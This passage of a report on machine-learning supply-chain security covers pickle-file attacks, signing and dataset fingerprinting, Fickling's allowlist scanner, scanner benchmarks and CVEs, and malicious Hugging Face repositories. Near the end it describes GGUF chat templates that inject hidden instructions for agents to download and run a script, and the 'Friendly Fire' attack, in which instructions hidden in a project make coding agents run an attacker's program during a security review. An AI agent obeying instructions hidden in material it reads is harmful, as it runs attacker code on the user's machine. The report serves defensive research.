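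Three Google researchers, Mihai Maruseac, Sarah Meiklejohn and Mark Lodato, have argued that model makers should use Sigstore and SLSA, according to ReversingLabs. Sigstore is an open-source project that provides tools for signing and checking software, and SLSA is a set of standards for preventing tampering while software is being built. The surveys of Hugging Face counted file formats and malicious code, not signatures, so they don't show how many publishers have followed the researchers' advice.

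A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since a particular person or organisation signed them. Like a checksum, it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker, and it would miss a Sleepy Pickle payload in a separate, unsigned file.

An AI bill of materials is meant to record what went into a model. Ordinary software bills of materials list the libraries a program uses, so that when someone finds a flaw in a library, its users know they are affected. The AI version adds things such as the training data. Its reliability depends on the person who fills it in, and Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) describes tools for producing one as still emerging. American government guidance from May 2025, published by IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, advises organisations to protect data from tampering at every stage of an AI system's life. But many organisations can't keep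 a full copy of their training data to check against, because it is too large or contains personal information.

Milanov wrote Datasig to get around this problem. It reduces a dataset to a small fingerprint, which people can compare with other fingerprints without seeing the data. Datasig first computes a hash for each item, a short code that changes if the item changes at all. It then uses a technique called MinHash to shrink the whole set of hashes to a list of 400 numbers. In the textbook version of MinHash, the program shuffles all possible hashes 400 times and each time records which of the dataset's hashes comes first. For two datasets *A* and *B*, the chance that the same hash comes first in both is

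*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items in the two combined. The proportion of the 400 positions where two fingerprints agree is therefore an estimate of *J*.

Trail of Bits gives Datasig's margin of error as about 5%, which matches the usual rule of one divided by the square root of the fingerprint's length, so halving the error would take a fingerprint four times as long. Milanov tested Datasig on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten-digit images. It estimated the overlap at 52.5% when one dataset was half of the other, and at 13% when the true figure was 14.28%.

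This is accurate enough to show that two models probably learned from much the same data, but poorly suited to finding a small amount of poisoned data. If someone added 60 bad images to MNIST's 60,000 training images, *J* would still be 99.9%, and the fingerprints would have about a two-in-three chance of matching at all 400 positions. Datasig also gives each dataset a unique identifier, which should be better at detecting changes. Neither the fingerprint nor the identifier would match a photograph to a resized copy, because the hashes would differ.

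A fingerprint also doesn't prove that a model was trained on the dataset it describes. The user must either trust that the developer fingerprinted the right data or have watched the training. Datasig also covers a different part of the supply chain from the one targeted by Sleepy Pickle, Milanov's 2024 attack. It examines data from before training, so it can't detect an attack that alters the model afterwards.

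Datasig worked with PyTorch's image datasets when Trail of Bits released it in May 2025, but support for Hugging Face was only planned. Its download page, Trail of Bits' *Dataset fingerprinting library*, lists version 0.0.1 and describes it as a proof of concept.

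## Allowlist scanning and attacks outside pickle, from September 2025 to 2026

In September 2025, Trail of Bits published Milanov's post about a new scanner for Fickling. The scanner is meant to help someone who already has a pickle file decide whether to load it, which signatures and fingerprints don't do.

### An allowlist for Fickling

Milanov argued that no denylist can be complete, because it would have to cover every function that an attacker could misuse in virtually every Python library. To confirm the gap, he and his colleagues uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the site's scanners passed it. The file could download a model of the attacker's choosing and load it in place of the expected one. As with Sleepy Pickle, the user would still get a working model. A firewall that blocks outgoing connections should stop this version of the attack.

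The new scanner works from an allowlist instead. Milanov counted an import as safe only if the imported object meets four conditions:

- It cannot run code or cause code to run, in any form.
- It cannot read or change the attributes or items of other objects.
- It cannot import anything else or get hold of something Python has already loaded.
- It cannot start another round of deserialization, even indirectly.

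The last three conditions matter because a function that looks harmless but can fetch another function is as dangerous as whatever it fetches. Milanov's team concluded from published research and their own experience that a file with only safe imports cannot carry any known pickle attack. They did not offer a proof covering unknown attacks.

An allowlist is useful only if it lets ordinary models load and is short enough for people to review. Milanov found that most popular models use the same few imports. His team inspected 3,000 pickle files from the top Hugging Face repositories and added the harmless imports to the list. They tested the scanner on clean files from public repositories and on malicious files they made by inserting payloads into some of the clean ones. It caught all the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones.

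The perfect score mainly confirms that the scanner follows its own list, since an inserted payload normally has to import something dangerous and the scanner blocks everything its reviewers haven't approved. The test didn't include malicious files found on public hubs, or files made by an attacker who had studied the list for mistakes. Milanov also didn't report how many files he tested, or whether the clean ones overlapped with the 3,000 used to write the list. If they did, the 99% figure is probably too high for unfamiliar files.

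Zhao and colleagues had found about one malicious model in 7,800. At that rate, a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would raise about 78 false alarms for every malicious model.

The tool is also in tension with Milanov's 2024 verdict that restricted loaders were ineffective. Fickling's protection is itself a restricted loader. It replaces Python's normal pickle loader, checks each import as the file loads and stops at the first one not on its list. PyTorch's weights-only mode, by then the default, works on the same principle. Milanov didn't compare the two or explain what had changed his mind. The best defence of his new position is that a restricted loader's effectiveness depends on the quality of its list, and that security specialists had reviewed Fickling's list against explicit conditions. He still advised people to avoid pickle if they could.

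Users can weaken the protection themselves by approving extra imports when a model won't load. Fickling's download page on PyPI explains how to do this and warns users to make sure the additions are safe. The developers also offer to review doubtful cases. This is better than an error message that only names what to approve, but someone in a hurry can ignore the offer.

### Independent tests of scanners

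Two research teams tested Fickling in 2026, and it did badly both times. Neither appears to have tested the load-time allowlist Milanov built.

Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, took a different approach from both kinds of list. They counted how often each pickle instruction appears in a file and trained a classifier to recognise the proportions typical of malicious files. They then compared it with existing scanners on 648 clean and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, using the F1 score. This combines precision *P*, the share of flagged files that really are malicious, with recall *R*, the share of malicious files that the scanner flags:

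*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A scanner that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, so its F1 score is low when most files are clean. The researchers reported an F1 score of 90.01% for their best classifier. They reported scores from 7.23% to 62.75% for the existing tools, with Fickling the highest.

These figures aren't comparable. Picklescan caught 77 of the 79 malicious files but flagged every clean one, which gives its reported score of 19.15% under the formula above. The classifier's 90.01% instead matches the average of two F1 scores, one for finding malicious files and one for finding clean ones. Its detection rates fit a test set in which it caught 14 of 16 malicious files and wrongly flagged 4 of 130 clean ones. Its F1 score for malicious files would then be about 82%, still the best in the test.

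Fickling's own score is also doubtful. It reportedly caught 57.14% of malicious files and passed 85.71% of clean ones, but those percentages and its F1 score can't all come from the full set of 727 files. They fit a sample of either 77 or 154, so Fickling probably returned no verdict on most of the collection. Ohayon and colleagues used a development version and relied on its rule-based warnings about suspicious operations, a general check that is separate from the load-time allowlist.

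The new classifier did worse on unfamiliar files. The team trained it on their own collection and tested it on the files assembled for *PickleBall*, where they reported an F1 score of 81.22%, compared with 86.79% for Picklescan and 76.09% for the *PickleBall* loader. The 81.22% looks too high, because the classifier caught 93.0% of malicious files but passed only 60.8% of clean ones, which works out to an F1 score of about 59% for a collection of that size. The team also reported that ModelScan flagged every clean file in this collection, whereas *PickleBall* had reported that it flagged 16 of 252. The size of the gap suggests that the two teams interpreted the tool's output differently.

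A smaller test included malicious files that other people had made and put on Hugging Face, which Milanov's test had lacked. The classifier caught all five, Picklescan and ModelScan caught four each, and Fickling's general check caught one. Five files are too few to rank the tools, but the result is a reason not to treat Fickling's general check as a substitute for the allowlist.

The second team tried to judge what a file does with its imports. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that follows a pickle file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones. It discards the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model, which decides whether those steps look like an ordinary model being rebuilt. The team tested the scanner on 959 clean and 92 malicious files. The percentages in the table cover only the files each tool managed to scan, and the F1 scores run from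 0 to 1.

| Scanner | Files scanned, of 1,051 | Clean files flagged | Malicious files missed | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 |
| Picklescan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 |

Milanov reported that Fickling passed 99% of clean files, but in the test by Qin and colleagues it flagged 99.5% of them, probably because the two tests used different lists. According to Qin and colleagues, the default list they tested permits only a few of Python's built-in items, such as sets and true-or-false values, so almost any real model fails. Milanov's list also includes items from machine-learning libraries. Outsiders have therefore not tested his figures, and a user who picks the wrong mode of Fickling will see almost every file flagged.

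*DITTO* also shows why a scanner that relies on a list of imports will sometimes misjudge a file, however good the list is. Many YOLO image-recognition models use a standard Python function that reads an object's attributes. Attackers use it too, and Milanov's second condition rules it out. Hugging Face had labelled 21 pickle files in popular new repositories "unsafe", most of them YOLO models, but Qin and colleagues found nothing malicious in any of the 21. People who repeatedly see warnings like these may learn to ignore them.

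Looking at context takes about four seconds a file instead of a fraction of a second. The result also depends on the language model, whereas an allowlist produces the same result each time. DITTO missed 24 malicious files, mostly harmless demonstrations of an attack, when it used GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default DeepSeek model, but it made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite.

### Flaws in Fickling

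Fickling had security flaws of its own. In January 2026, Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-22609* (2026) recorded that its list of unsafe imports had omitted several high-risk Python modules, so malicious files that used them could pass. Version 0.1.7 fixed this. The flaw supports Milanov's argument against denylists, since specialists at his former employer had not managed to write a complete one.

CIRCL's March advisory *GHSA-WCCX-J62J-R448* described a gap in Fickling versions up to 0.1.8. The general load-time check didn't cover every way of loading a pickle file, so a program could turn on protection everywhere and still run a malicious file.

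The flaw most relevant to the 2025 work became public in July. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14535*, an entry in the American government's vulnerability database, it affected Fickling versions up to 0.1.11. A programming error meant that the allowlist check in Fickling's static scan, which examines a file without loading it, never took effect. The error would have made the scan too lenient, so it can't explain the false alarms in *DITTO*. The load-time allowlist is a separate mode. Milanov's four conditions cannot prevent this kind of mistake, in which a program has an allowlist but doesn't use it.

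### Attacks that need no pickle

Pickle is now uncommon among popular new models. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, and 9.3% contained pickle files. *PickleBall*'s figure of 44.9% for March 2025 included older repositories, so the difference doesn't measure a decline. Ohayon and colleagues report that people uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files to Hugging Face over two recent quarters, compared with about 900,000 in safetensors. Both findings can be true if many of the pickle files are in repositories that few people use.

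Some attacks don't use pickle. In May 2026 a repository imitating OpenAI's Privacy Filter appeared on Hugging Face, with a description copied almost word for word from the original. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reported that the repository included a Python script that downloaded and ran a program for stealing information from Windows computers. The user had to run the script, but neither a pickle scanner nor a safer model format would have blocked it.

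The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026). Attackers may have inflated these numbers to make the repository look trustworthy. Investigators found six more repositories with a similar script, several of them named after well-known models. The case shows that users can follow Milanov's advice to use only models from trusted organisations and still mistake an imitation for the real thing. The credential-stealing repositories that JFrog traced to an AI agent in November also relied on people trusting what looked like a model.

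The five malicious GGUF repositories that Düzgün found in November are about one in 655,000 of the public model repositories on Hugging Face. The rate among GGUF repositories must be higher, because many of the public repositories have no GGUF files. Neither rate is comparable with the one in 7,800 that Zhao and colleagues found, because they looked for malicious code in other formats.

The total of 2,428 downloads is an even weaker guide to the number of victims than it first appears. Two of the five repositories belonged to the campaign with the hidden Windows program, and the attacker didn't change their chat templates to print the unpacking command until 26 November, the day of the scan. Anyone who downloaded those models earlier received the hidden program, but their copy of the template didn't print the command.

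The other three repositories came from a second attacker and targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained a particular phrase, their templates added a false instruction for the agent to download and run a script. The user would not see this instruction in the chat window. The attack could work only if the model was running as an agent with access to the command line, so ordinary chatbot users would have been safe from it.

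Researchers had already demonstrated such templates. Düzgün credits Pillar Security with showing hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues with testing the attack on 18 models in 2026. In the November cases, the attack appeared on a public hub rather than in research.

Safetensors would have prevented part of the first campaign. The attacker hid a program in extra data at the end of the file, which programs that run GGUF models ignore. The safetensors loader rejects files with extra data at the end because of a fix that followed the 2023 audit. However, safetensors models also come with chat templates, usually in a separate file, and an attacker can still use one to slip instructions into what the model reads. Checking that the weights contain no code is therefore no longer enough.

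### AI agents that review untrusted code

Milanov's most recent work concerns agents that read untrusted material. On 8 July 2026, he and Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, published an attack called "Friendly Fire". They showed that instructions hidden in an open-source project can cause Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to run an attacker's program on the user's computer when the user has only asked for a security review.

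The agents were running in modes that let them approve commands they judged safe. The same attack worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 and on GPT-5.5, according to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*. It was a proof of concept, not an attack found in use.

Khlaaf and Milanov concluded that such agents are unfit for safety-critical and national-security work, mainly because a language model can't reliably distinguish the material it is examining from instructions it should follow. They don't believe that changes to the model can fix this. They also don't think that having a person approve each command solves the problem, since people under time pressure tend to trust the machine or tire of the prompts. This problem is harder than the one Milanov faced with pickle, because a program can check the imports named in a pickle file against a list, and no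 equivalent list exists for sentences.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond to ITPro's request for comment before publication. Khlaaf and Milanov had informed both companies and offered to help verify the findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. They noted that the attack fell outside the companies' policies for reporting security flaws.

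Roey Eliyahu, chief executive of Salt Security, agreed that the weakness was structural, because the same attack had worked on two companies' products. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI also accepted that training could not remove the weakness, but rejected the conclusion that it rules out using AI for defensive work. He blamed the common practice of giving one agent untrusted material, the power to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only an automatic safety check to restrain it. He wanted developers to separate those powers.

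DITTO comes close to the separation Mahammadli recommends. Its language model reads a record of what a pickle file would do and returns a verdict, but it can't run anything. Hidden instructions could therefore mislead it without taking over the computer. Qin and colleagues tried one such instruction and DITTO still detected the attack, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated one might succeed.

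Separation would stop the attack that Khlaaf and Milanov demonstrated, and for most companies that is probably reason enough to keep using AI reviewers in a restricted form. It doesn't answer their whole objection, which also covers agents that read untrusted material and only inform safety-critical decisions. Such an agent can still tell its user that a malicious file is safe, even if it can't run commands.
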